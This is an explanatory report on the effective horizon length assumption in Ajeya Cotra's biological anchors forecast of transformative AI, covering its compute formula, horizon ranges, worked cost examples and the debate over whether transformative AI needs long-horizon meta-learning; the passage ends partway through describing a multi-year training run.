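# The effective horizon length assumption in compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

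## The biological anchors forecast and the terms it uses

Effective horizon length is a term in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), an influential forecast of when artificial intelligence will transform the world economy. It measures how much experience an AI model must work through, on average, before one can tell whether a change to the model improved it. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the forecast as a long draft report. She let the term range from one second to 32 years and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. If useful feedback arrives every second, training takes comparatively little computation. If each piece of feedback takes a year of simulated experience, the same number of lessons takes about thirty million times as much. If transformative AI can learn from shorter stretches of experience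 than forecasters assumed, they overestimated the computation it requires.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra quantified this as the economy doubling every two and a half years, instead of roughly every 25 as it does now. Under this definition, the effect could come from one program or a whole industry of them. To simplify the calculation, she asked when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies, deployed everywhere, would speed up growth that much.

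Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast to guide its grants. Cotra told Filan that the most important question was whether one could make a credible case for a chance in the tens of percent of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If so, the organisation could put more money into AI risk and target it more specifically, since it could guess which institutions and designs would matter. If transformative AI were 40 to 80 years away, slower investments such as work with high-school students would have looked better. Cotra did most of the work on the report between May 2019 and July 2020, she recalled in *two year update on my personal ai timelines* (2022). *draft report on ai timelines*, the post that released the report, warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

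### Parameters, compute and feedback

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or half a sentence, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters. They start at random values, and training changes them until the outputs are right. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) gives the standard example of a network that is shown a million photographs labeled "dog" or "cat". After each guess, its parameters are adjusted to make the right answer more likely next time. Nobody has to write down what a dog looks like, but training requires many examples, and each one takes computation to process.

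Forecasters measure that computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. These totals can reach 10²³ or more, so forecasters compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Size raises the bill twice. In a simple network each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition every time the network runs, so a larger model costs more per example, and it also needs more examples. Researchers estimate how many more with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many training runs and that relate a model's size to its data, its compute and its performance. In Cotra's central estimate the data requirement grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. A model ten times larger then needs about six times as much data, and roughly sixty times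 as much compute. (In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, a correction that comes up in the readers' discussion of *two year update on my personal ai timelines*.)

The two main kinds of training differ in what counts as one example. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The text contains the right answer, so the model gets feedback at every token.

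In reinforcement learning (RL), a model takes actions and the training procedure rewards their results, without supplying correct answers. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the start to the final reward, and it can be long. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 mostly by playing against itself. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system chose an action on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per episode, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. A player that learned only who won would get one correction for those 20,000 decisions, whereas a language model gets one for each token it reads in pretraining.

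Berner and colleagues rewarded intermediate events, such as the death of a character or the collection of resources, as well as the final result. They reported that these extra rewards were important for successful training. Useful feedback can therefore arrive before an episode ends.

Learners also differ in sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience they need to reach a given level of skill. The neural networks of 2020 needed far more than people do. Professional video-game players train for a few years. By Cotra's count, OpenAI Five played 7,000 years of Dota, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played 400,000 years of the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI's text model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about 3,000 years of reading at a human pace.

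### Six anchors

Earlier forecasts had also compared computers with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra thought these forecasts left out the search for the right program. She told Filan that a computer powerful enough to run a mind is of little use without one. In machine learning, training is how that search is done, so she asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020.

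Nobody knew how much computation training would take, so Cotra set out six hypotheses, each anchored in biology. Two of them give a total directly. Under the lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, adjusted for less efficient engineering. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years) performs 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cotra raised this by about three orders of magnitude to make the adjustment. Under the evolution anchor, training has to repeat the work of natural selection, so it takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. She put that at 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP.

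The three neural network hypotheses start from the size of the model instead. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that each fires about once a second, performing the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. That gives roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra multiplied this by ten because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts; her example to Filan was the camera compared with the eye. A network of that size would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters if it resembled the networks of 2020, and a scaling law then gives the number of data points it needs.

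The three hypotheses differ in how much experience goes into each data point. It is seconds to minutes under the short-horizon hypothesis, hours to days under the medium-horizon hypothesis, and weeks to decades under the long-horizon hypothesis. In the examples Cotra gave Filan, a data point might be one word that a language model tries to predict, a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a college mathematics problem before looking at the answer. The longest example was an animal's whole life, up to the point where it has or has not reproduced.

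The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation per second but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes, not whole brains. Evolution got feedback roughly once a generation, so Cotra assumed a horizon of one to 32 years for this anchor.

In these four hypotheses, then, the horizon multiplies the cost: compute per second of experience, times seconds per data point, times the number of data points. It plays no part in the lifetime and evolution totals. Cotra's medians and weights were these:

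| Hypothesis | Median training compute, 2020 algorithms | Probability | Horizon length enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | No |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% | Yes |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% | Yes |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | Yes |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% | Yes |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | No |
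| More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% | No |

The forecast assigned three quarters of its probability to hypotheses that need a value for the horizon. Medium horizons got the largest share, and short horizons got more than long ones. Karnofsky reported that technical reviewers disputed this part of the analysis, which tries to estimate how much compute each try at a task takes, more than any other part.

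Cotra made a further adjustment against the hypotheses that required the least computation. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million and used about 10²³ FLOP. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She applied the same argument, with decreasing force, to amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and 10% of that in the short-horizon one. Cotra presented this as only a rough argument from efficient markets.

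### From a compute requirement to a date

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, the short-horizon median would have cost a hundred trillion dollars. The second half of the forecast is about how fast that gap closes. The research group Epoch AI laid out the assumptions in a 2022 summary. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, and the price of computation halves every two and a half. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. (Algorithms have since improved much faster than that, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts.)

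Together, these trends multiply the progress a project can buy by about two and a half each year. While they all last, each order of magnitude added to the requirement delays the forecast date by roughly two and a half years. Disagreements about feedback during training can therefore lead to forecasts that differ by decades.

Cotra expressed the compute requirement as a probability distribution. For any given year, the chance that someone can afford to train a transformative model is the share of that distribution below the amount of compute the richest project could buy. According to Epoch AI, this gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. The probability stays well below 100% partly because she assumed that if all six anchors were too low, nobody would build transformative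 AI this century. She told Filan that her estimate of the requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude and that people should remain very uncertain after reading the report.

### Games and text in 2019 and 2020

When Cotra was writing, the AI systems that had used the most compute came from two quite different kinds of training. One was reinforcement learning, which was mainly how OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Its network was small, with about 159 million parameters, but Berner and colleagues report that training it took 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²² FLOP. AlphaStar took around 10²³ FLOP, more than any other training run of 2019.

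GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, about a month before Cotra finished her report. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts its training compute at about 10²³ FLOP as well, so an observer could not have told from compute alone which kind of training would lead.

There were reasons to focus on games. Cotra told Filan that the Atari-playing systems of 2015 optimized for outcomes within only about the next seven seconds, while the Dota and StarCraft systems did so over about the next five to ten minutes. Harder and more realistic tasks seemed likely to lengthen this horizon further.

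Text prediction had produced some modest tools by then. TabNine, a code-completion service from 2019, used a version of GPT-2 trained further on about two million code files, and Microsoft described a similar service in May 2020. Cotra thought such models were "a little bit useful" for routine programming and expected them to improve. But she judged GPT-3 much less useful than a person in virtually every language-based job, even though it had been trained on many times more text than anyone could read.

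Some of the researchers Cotra consulted expected that learning to predict the next piece of data would make up almost all of the training, and that other skills would follow with a little extra training. Others thought a sizeable part of the training would have to consist of long episodes, mainly so that the model could learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra initially leaned towards the second view, but by the end she described herself as "ultimately very uncertain".

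## What effective horizon length means and how it multiplies training compute

Training a neural network consists of many small changes to its parameters, each worth keeping only if it makes the model better. Cotra defines effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before one can say, at a chosen level of confidence, whether a small change has made its performance better or worse. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, quotes the definition at length.

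Cotra measures the data in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read ordinary text at three to four words per second, so for a language model a subjective second is three to four words, however fast the hardware runs. A model that processes 3,000 to 4,000 words in one second of real time has processed a thousand subjective seconds of text, according to Epoch AI's summary.

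The unit therefore counts what the model processes, which can be much less than the time that passes in the task. Suppose a model spends an hour choosing an investment and the result arrives five simulated years later. If the model has nothing to do in the meantime, the episode requires enough compute to run the model for one hour and to simulate the five years. Cotra expected simulating the environment to take much less compute than running the agent.

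Text prediction has one of the shortest horizons. The model guesses a token, and comparing the guess with the actual next token gives some evidence about whether a change to the model helped. Cotra set her lower bound at one subjective second because the shortest-horizon problems of 2020 were close to it. Epoch AI suggests that the horizon for labeling a sentence true or false might be the length of the sentence. In Cotra's StarCraft example, a ten-minute game gives only one piece of feedback for 600 seconds of play. With the same model and the same number of data points, learning from such games would take 600 times as much compute as learning from one-second predictions.

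### What makes a horizon long

The most obvious cause of a long effective horizon is sparse feedback, such as when a model playing Dota 2 learns only who won. Intermediate rewards like those OpenAI used come more often, but they are proxies for winning and may be noisy or biased. A team can collect plenty of resources and still lose, so a model that learns from resource counts may need many games before a real improvement can be detected.

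Some consequences also take a long time to appear. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, compares balancing a pole on one's hand with running a company. The pole starts to fall within a second of a mistake, while the effects of a bad business decision may take months or years to show. The post estimates that these delays differ by up to eight orders of magnitude.

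Chance lengthens the horizon too. A good poker player loses many hands, so one hand is poor evidence about a small change in strategy. Rare but very important inputs also lengthen the horizon. A driving model might almost never encounter a child running into the road, so a change that affects only how it responds would make no difference in most of the data. Cotra expected reinforcement learning problems to have longer horizons than text prediction or image labeling, though with a lot of variation within each kind.

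In the interview with Filan, Cotra used a narrower notion of horizon length. Filan had asked whether it was closely related to the randomness of the training signal. Cotra answered with the example of an image classifier that is told only half the time, or 1% of the time, whether its guess was right. It needs more images, but no image depends on an earlier guess, so the developer can process them all in parallel. An agent making coffee, by contrast, has to walk to the kitchen, put on the pot, wait for it to boil and pour before it can receive even a perfectly reliable verdict. She considered coffee the task with the longer horizon and less noise. By the written definition, both tasks have a longer horizon than ordinary image labeling, since both require more data before one can tell whether a change helped.

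Cotra's forecast uses the narrower reading, in which the horizon mainly means how long a model must act before it gets useful feedback. She estimated how data requirements grow with model size by looking at existing tasks, and she was willing to assume that those tasks already contained a typical amount of noise. She was less willing to assume that their horizons were typical, because researchers were moving towards tasks with longer ones. Lengthening the horizon further to allow for ordinary noise therefore risks counting the same data twice.

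The same task can have different effective horizons under different training. For example, a developer could shorten the coffee-making agent's horizon by rewarding each step in the right direction. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* adds that a developer can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on the long one, either by transferring skills from a different task or by preparing a series of harder and harder versions. In that case, a formula that uses the task's natural horizon overestimates the compute. The post proposes splitting training into phases and estimating the compute for each. For a language model, pretraining has a horizon of one token, and later training on human ratings of its answers arguably has a longer one. The author had not yet tested this approach.

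Effective horizon length also differs from the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures, which is the length of task a finished AI agent can complete. The AI Futures Project discusses both in its post and notes that the definitions differ.

### The formula

For the three neural network hypotheses and the genome anchor, Cotra estimates training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

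- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. Her central estimate is 10¹⁶.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point.
- P is the number of parameters, with a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ for the neural network hypotheses.
- K and α are the constants of the scaling law that turns parameters into a number of data points. In her worked example K is 1,700 and α is 0.8.

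The units cancel: operations per second, times seconds per data point, times data points, gives operations.

P depends on F. Typical networks in 2020 performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would have to run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second. She compared this rate with synapses, which fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, with reading speed, and with the reaction times of fighter pilots and competitive gamers, which are about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which implies 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Developers would prefer fewer parameters, because that also reduces the data they need. For simplicity, she set P to about 1/30 of F.

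With these central values, P^α is about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by K gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter. Multiplying by F gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of horizon:

training FLOP ≈ 6.5 × 10³⁰ × H

Total training compute is proportional to the effective horizon length, H. It is 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP if H is one second and 6.5 × 10³⁹ FLOP if H is a billion seconds.

Errors in model size have a larger effect, since a tenfold error changes the total about sixtyfold. Cotra told Filan that the brain's computing power was the most important number to get right, because every anchor depends on it, and that horizon length came second. But her estimate of the brain's computing power was uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, whereas H could vary by nine.

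Strict proportionality to H is an assumption. It is easiest to accept in an artificial case where a blank screen follows every frame of a video game, so the model has to process twice as much data to learn the same things. On a chart of data against model size with logarithmic axes, the longer horizon raises the whole line without changing its slope. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* likewise describes the horizon as a multiplier on the scaling law. Real tasks differ in more than padding, though. A task with a longer horizon might also need more or fewer data points, in which case K or α would have to change along with H.

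The correction in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) raises α from 0.8 to about 1. According to a comment on a LessWrong post about the paper, a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated, because 100,000 to the power 0.2 is 10. Changing α also requires re-estimating K, previously 1,700, because the two constants describe the same fitted curve. The correction raises the number of data points, and each one still requires F × H in compute.

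The formula leaves out calendar time, which is also a problem for long horizons. Cotra told Filan that with 100 million data points, it is often most effective to process 100,000 in parallel and make only 1,000 changes to the model in sequence. That works well when a data point takes a second. If each one takes a subjective year, the 1,000 changes take 1,000 subjective years, and a model running at a thousand times human speed would still need a year. For this reason, Cotra expected that long-horizon training would need a model to run thousands of times per second. She was fairly optimistic about parallel training for short and medium horizons and quite unsure about the longest ones.

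### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra considered every value of H from one second to several years plausible, and extended the range to a billion seconds, or 32 years, which is longer than people took to grow up and have children in the environment where humans evolved. She divided the range, "somewhat arbitrarily", into three parts of three orders of magnitude each. She used a log-uniform distribution within each part, which makes every factor of ten equally likely. The midpoint of each part is therefore the square root of the product of its two ends, or about 32 seconds for the part from 1 to 1,000 seconds.

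| Hypothesis | Range of H, in subjective seconds | Midpoint | Formula with central values | Cotra: median FLOP, weight | Epoch AI: median FLOP, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹, 20% | 10³², 15% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million (1.7 weeks) | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴, 30% | 3 × 10³⁴, 30% |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion (32 years) | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸, 15% | 10³⁷, 20% |

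Cotra's naive starting point was a horizon of months or years, because evolution selected animals for learning ability over generations of about that length. She thought developers could plausibly shorten this by two or three orders of magnitude, which would bring it into the medium range, so she preferred that range. Reaching the short range would take a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude.

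Cotra's text gives the lower bound of the long range as 8.8 hours, which is the midpoint of the medium range. This is almost certainly a slip, because a range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would cover four and a half orders of magnitude instead of three, and its midpoint would be about two months, not the one year she gives. Epoch AI gives the correct bound of one million seconds.

The medians are harder to reconcile. The midpoints of H are three orders of magnitude apart, so one would expect the compute estimates to be as well, but Cotra's are about three and a half apart and Epoch AI's about two and a half. The formula's results for the central values are roughly 20, 7 and 2 times Cotra's medians. She calculated her medians by combining wide probability distributions for the inputs, so an exact match would be surprising. Her adjustment against low-compute training runs doesn't explain the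 gap at the short end, since removing low values raises a median. The medians are clearly rough, although a factor of 20 is modest in a forecast that spans 22 orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's 2022 summary also gives short horizons five percentage points less weight than Cotra did, and long horizons five points more. The rest of this report uses only Cotra's medians and weights from July 2020, with the bound of the long-horizon range corrected.

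### What it would cost to learn new video games

Cotra applied the formula to the smaller problem of training a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need several hours to get good at a new game, so she assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She based the model's size on animal brains. There is solid evidence that mice learn complex behaviors, and more ambiguous evidence for smaller animals. A mouse brain has about 10¹² synapses, which she converted to about 10¹² FLOP per second. She chose a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹.

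P^0.8 is then about 3.8 × 10⁷. Multiplying this by 1,700 gives 65 billion data points. Each data point is an hour of play, so the model would train for 2.3 × 10¹⁴ subjective seconds, or more than seven million years. At 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, training would take 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cotra rounded this to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and estimated the cost at $200 million, assuming 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

The calculation printed in her report does not produce her result, because it has 10¹¹, the value of F, where the number of parameters should be. As printed, it gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of almost $4 billion. To get her result, one has to use the 3 × 10⁹ parameters she stated just before the calculation.

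Cotra was not surprised that nobody had demonstrated such a model by 2020, since it would have cost $200 million and not been particularly valuable. She then estimated the cost if the number of parameters that mattered was only the number of bytes in the mouse genome, about 7.5 × 10⁸, with one hour-long data point per parameter. She gave a figure of $2.25 million, though her numbers multiply to something closer to $2.7 million. AI companies could easily have afforded that, but no model could yet learn a complex new skill over several minutes of experience, so she took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

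Both inferences rest on the one-hour horizon, which Cotra assumed rather than measured. If a minute of play were enough to tell whether a change to the model had helped, her $200 million cost estimate would fall to about $4 million, and cost would no longer explain why nobody had built the model.

### Averaging over skills with different horizons

So far H has been a single number, but most training teaches several skills at once, and their horizons differ. In StarCraft, a player uses reflexes continuously, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the whole game. A language model learns grammar from neighboring words, but it needs much longer passages to learn that a character in a novel should keep the same name. The effective horizon of the whole problem is an average of these horizons, weighted by the number of data points of each length. Cotra described several views of what that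 average might be.

In her toy example, an agent has to control many complicated actuators in its body in order to move at all. Once it can move, it can go left or right. Moving left for 10,000 timesteps earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns nothing. Finding out which way to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but the answer ("keep going left") is so simple that it should take few examples. Learning to move is very complicated, but the feedback comes quickly. If the agent needs N short data points and M long ones, the average horizon is

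(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

The average stays close to 1 when M is small enough. With one long data point in 100,000, the average is 1.1. At one in 10,000, it is 2, and the long data points use half of the compute. At one in 100, it is about 101, and they use 99%. To keep the average close to 1, the share of long data points has to be smaller than the ratio of the short horizon to the long one.

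Cotra thought Dota might be a real case of this kind. In her report, a typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five's horizon is only about two minutes (less than the figure she later gave Filan). The system's very strong close combat made up for its mediocre strategy over the whole game. She suggested, as a plausible reading only, that it devoted few of its parameters to strategy and needed few long examples to learn it.

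A less favorable view is that a fixed fraction p of the data must be long, say 1% or 10%, because the model cannot learn some essential behavior otherwise. The average horizon is then at least p times the long horizon, and the one-second data hardly affects it. If the long behavior has a horizon of one year, 1% of the data brings the average to almost four days, in the medium range, and 10% brings it to about five weeks, in the long range. Spreading the data evenly over all timescales also gives a long average. With a tenth of the data at each power of ten from one second to a billion seconds, the average is about three and a half years. Cotra suggested that the genome anchor could be a variant of this view, in which the amount of information in the genome indicates how much the model must learn over long horizons.

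She also sketched a model between these views, in which skills learned over short times carry over to longer ones, but only partially. A share q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, a share q of what remains goes to the next, and so on. With ten horizons from one second to a billion, the longest takes whatever is left at the end. For q = 0.8 the calculation looks like this:

| Horizon, in subjective seconds | Share of data points | Seconds added to the average |
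|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.64% | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.128% | 12.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.0256% | 25.6 |
| 1 million | 0.00512% | 51.2 |
| 10 million | 0.001024% | 102.4 |
| 100 million | 0.0002048% | 204.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000512% (the remainder) | 512 |
| All | 100% | 921, or about 15 minutes |

Each row has a fifth as many data points as the one above it, but each data point lasts ten times as long, so the contribution to the average doubles. Over half of the average comes from the last row, which holds about one data point in two million. Training the brain-sized model on 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points would still take more than 300 million episodes of 32 years each.

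With q = 0.2, the contribution grows eightfold from one horizon to the next, and the average is 4.4 years. At q = 0.5, the average is about 25 days. At q = 0.9, the number of data points falls exactly as fast as their length grows, and the average is only nine seconds. Plausible-looking values of q therefore cover all three of Cotra's ranges. The average also depends on the cutoff. If nothing with a horizon longer than ten million seconds (about four months) were necessary, the average at q = 0.8 would fall from 15 minutes to about four.

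Cotra had no measurement of p or q. She noted that it is hard to find out what fraction of an agent's capacity goes to a particular skill, and doubted whether that was even a reasonable way to describe a network. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes two ways to estimate H, neither satisfactory. One is to fit a scaling law to the task, which takes so much careful experimentation that even OpenAI has made mistakes. The other is to think through the task's feedback loops. This probably overestimates H, because someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback in far less than months or years. The piece tentatively recommends keeping a broad distribution over H and perhaps leaning towards shorter horizons, since developers have so often turned long tasks into short learning problems.

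## The argument that transformative AI needs long-horizon training

Developers have often turned long tasks into short learning problems, but the ability to learn may be harder to train that way. To find out whether a change has made a model a better learner, developers have to give it something to learn, and people need months or years to learn a trade. Cotra thought this was the most likely reason transformative AI might need long-horizon training. However, she gave the long-horizon hypothesis a probability of only 15%, and after presenting the argument for it, she listed six ways developers might avoid long-horizon training.

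She set the argument out in three steps, which contain five separate claims:

1. A transformative model must be able to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person.
2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is far less efficient than people are, and researchers are unlikely to close the gap soon by designing a better method by hand.
3. Developers will therefore have to rely on meta-learning, which means training a model until it has its own internal process for learning new skills.
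4. Natural selection gave animals such a process, over many generations that each lasted months or years.
5. It may therefore take about one generation of subjective time to tell which of two similar models is the better learner.

Cotra took only the length of a data point from evolution here. She still used the scaling law to estimate the number of data points, so she was not claiming that training would take as much computation as natural selection did.

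### Why a model would have to learn like a person

The need for human-like learning comes partly from how Cotra framed the problem. She imagined a single model, trained in 2020, that made the world economy double by about 2024. If it did this by taking over a wide range of jobs, it would have to learn new skills at work as people do. If it instead sped up research on another powerful technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, by much more than ten times, it would have to learn a new research field with very little help, because human researchers could not keep up. Either way, the model would have to handle situations that its training data did not fully cover.

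A model can be useful without this ability. Cotra thought models trained on short horizons could automate more than 5% of economically valuable labor, or make it much more efficient. For customer service, a developer could pretrain a model on internet text, train it further on call transcripts, and then improve it with reinforcement learning on ratings from customers or supervisors. The horizon would be at most the length of a call. She guessed it would be much shorter, since much of the work is learning to produce sensible English, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

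In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo proposed two tests for any forecast that rests on a special property of the brain. The property must be necessary for transformative AI, and developers must be unlikely to achieve it soon after they can train brain-sized networks for long enough. Many such arguments fail these tests. Similarly, nobody in the late 1800s knew how birds could soar long distances without flapping their wings, but airplanes did not need that ability.

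Kokotajlo thought sample efficiency did better on these tests than most properties did. The argument was that transformative AI would have to do things like manage corporations, lead armies and design chips. By the time a slow learner had enough experience of such work, the world might have changed, and the learner would have made many expensive mistakes. Kokotajlo did not accept this argument. He had made up its claims because they sounded plausible, had not checked them, and thought some were false. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as well that a flying machine had to match the energy efficiency of birds.

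The case that transformative AI needs human-like learning is weaker if many systems share the work. Cotra told Filan that several specialized models, together with some ordinary programming, might transform the economy before any single model could. A developer can also train a model once and run a million copies, whereas each surgeon must be trained separately, so inefficient learning costs much less per worker. Copying helps much more with skills that stay useful for years than with a research field that changes every month. If AI systems sped up research or growth tenfold while developers still had to retrain them on large amounts of data for each new skill, that would show human-like learning was unnecessary.

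### Gradient descent and meta-learning

For each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It follows the same rule whatever the examples are about. A person who loses a game can work out which decision was the mistake and change only that, and Cotra thought this might be why people need so much less experience to learn. AlphaStar practised for 400,000 subjective years, 100,000 times as much as a professional player does in four years, and GPT-3 read for 3,000 subjective years. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without dramatically improving its sample efficiency, so she doubted that they would soon design a method nearly as sample-efficient as people.

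These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap, because someone who takes up StarCraft can already see, read and plan, while a new network starts with random parameters. In an online discussion of his post, Kokotajlo suggested that much of people's advantage might come from earlier experience, just as GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples after its long pretraining. If so, it would be better to compare a person with a pretrained model when both face something new, and AlphaStar's practice time is little evidence of how they would compare. The claim that gradient descent is too inefficient would be wrong if a pretrained model could master an unfamiliar profession through gradient descent alone, from about as many examples as a trainee sees.

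Larger networks learn more from the same data, but in the argument Kokotajlo sketched, the trend suggests they would still learn less from it than people do, even if they were a few orders of magnitude larger. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, also expected neural network training to stay less efficient than human learning. He trusted the scaling laws, and he thought evolution had given people prior knowledge that developers would find hard to supply, so networks would need more data to compensate.

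Meta-learning uses gradient descent, which is inefficient, to produce a more efficient learner. For example, a developer could give a model thousands of different video games and reward it for how well it plays each new one after an hour of practice. Gradient descent would slowly change the parameters over millions of such hours. Within each hour, the model would use its own learning process to work out the rules and improve. The developer would only need to do the slow training once, and the model could then learn each new skill quickly.

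Cotra saw few alternatives to long-horizon training. She told Filan that some people expected a model with the right curriculum to eventually take over its own learning, which would greatly reduce the compute needed for training. She was not convinced, and two-stage methods, such as an automated search for better network designs, did not seem to her to have worked very well.

The bigger gap in the argument is that a model may learn how to learn without any training on long episodes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could do many language tasks after seeing a few examples. Cotra was impressed but noted that people would understand most of these tasks from a description and finish them in under a minute. She thought GPT-3 couldn't learn harder things, such as a new video game, because of some combination of too small a model and too short a horizon. In 2020 no one could separate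 these two explanations. If larger models, still trained mostly with quick feedback, began to learn skills that take people hours, size would have been the main obstacle.

### From generations to data points

There is good evidence that animals evolved to learn. Bees, mice, octopuses and crows can learn skills their ancestors never needed, and trainers teach dogs over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. Cotra inferred that, over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection had improved the traits that support learning, including the layout of the brain, attention, motivation and the course of childhood.

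It is much less clear that the length of a generation is evidence about the horizon needed for training. Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, so its feedback takes about a generation for every trait, including eyesight. Yet developers train image classifiers with feedback on every picture. The same reasoning would give vision a horizon of months or years, which is too long by many orders of magnitude. The argument therefore needs another reason to treat learning differently from vision, and the only obvious one is that it takes a long time to tell whether a system learns well.

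How long the horizon must be depends on what the model has to learn. Cotra's example of meta-learning was learning a new video game, with an assumed horizon of one hour, which falls in her medium range. Learning what a guide dog is trained to do would put the horizon in the long range. So even if transformative AI requires meta-learning, the horizon is long only if learning over months requires abilities that a model cannot acquire by practicing on skills that take hours to learn. A developer could test this by ranking several models on how well they learn in an hour and comparing them on skills that take weeks to learn. If the rankings usually agreed, a horizon of an hour would be enough. The length of the tasks that a finished model can complete is weaker evidence, because a model can complete a long task with skills it already has. METR (2026) warns that its time horizon does not measure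 how long an AI can work independently.

Evolution also favored learning from little data for reasons that do not apply to AI developers. An animal with a longer childhood has more time to be eaten or to have an accident, so Kokotajlo thought that evolving an instinct would often work better than allowing more practice. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update made a similar point, that an organism can double its data only by living twice as long. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Animals may therefore have become efficient learners because experience was slow and dangerous to gain, and if so, their efficiency is only weak evidence that AI needs to be as efficient.

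One generation could also be too short an estimate of natural selection's effective horizon length. Animals with slightly better genes often die young, so a single life is poor evidence about whether a mutation helps. Under the definition as written, natural selection would have a horizon of many lifetimes. The forecast avoids this by accounting for ordinary noise in the scaling law rather than in the horizon length.

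### A training run with episodes that last for years

The long-horizon training run that Cotra described in most detail imitates this evolutionary history. Several copies of an agent compete and cooperate to collect reward in varied, rich simulated worlds. Each episode lasts several subjective years. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, an evolutionary algorithm or both to increase the agent's average reward per episode, and repeats the process. The agent's rivals improve along with it because they are copies of it.

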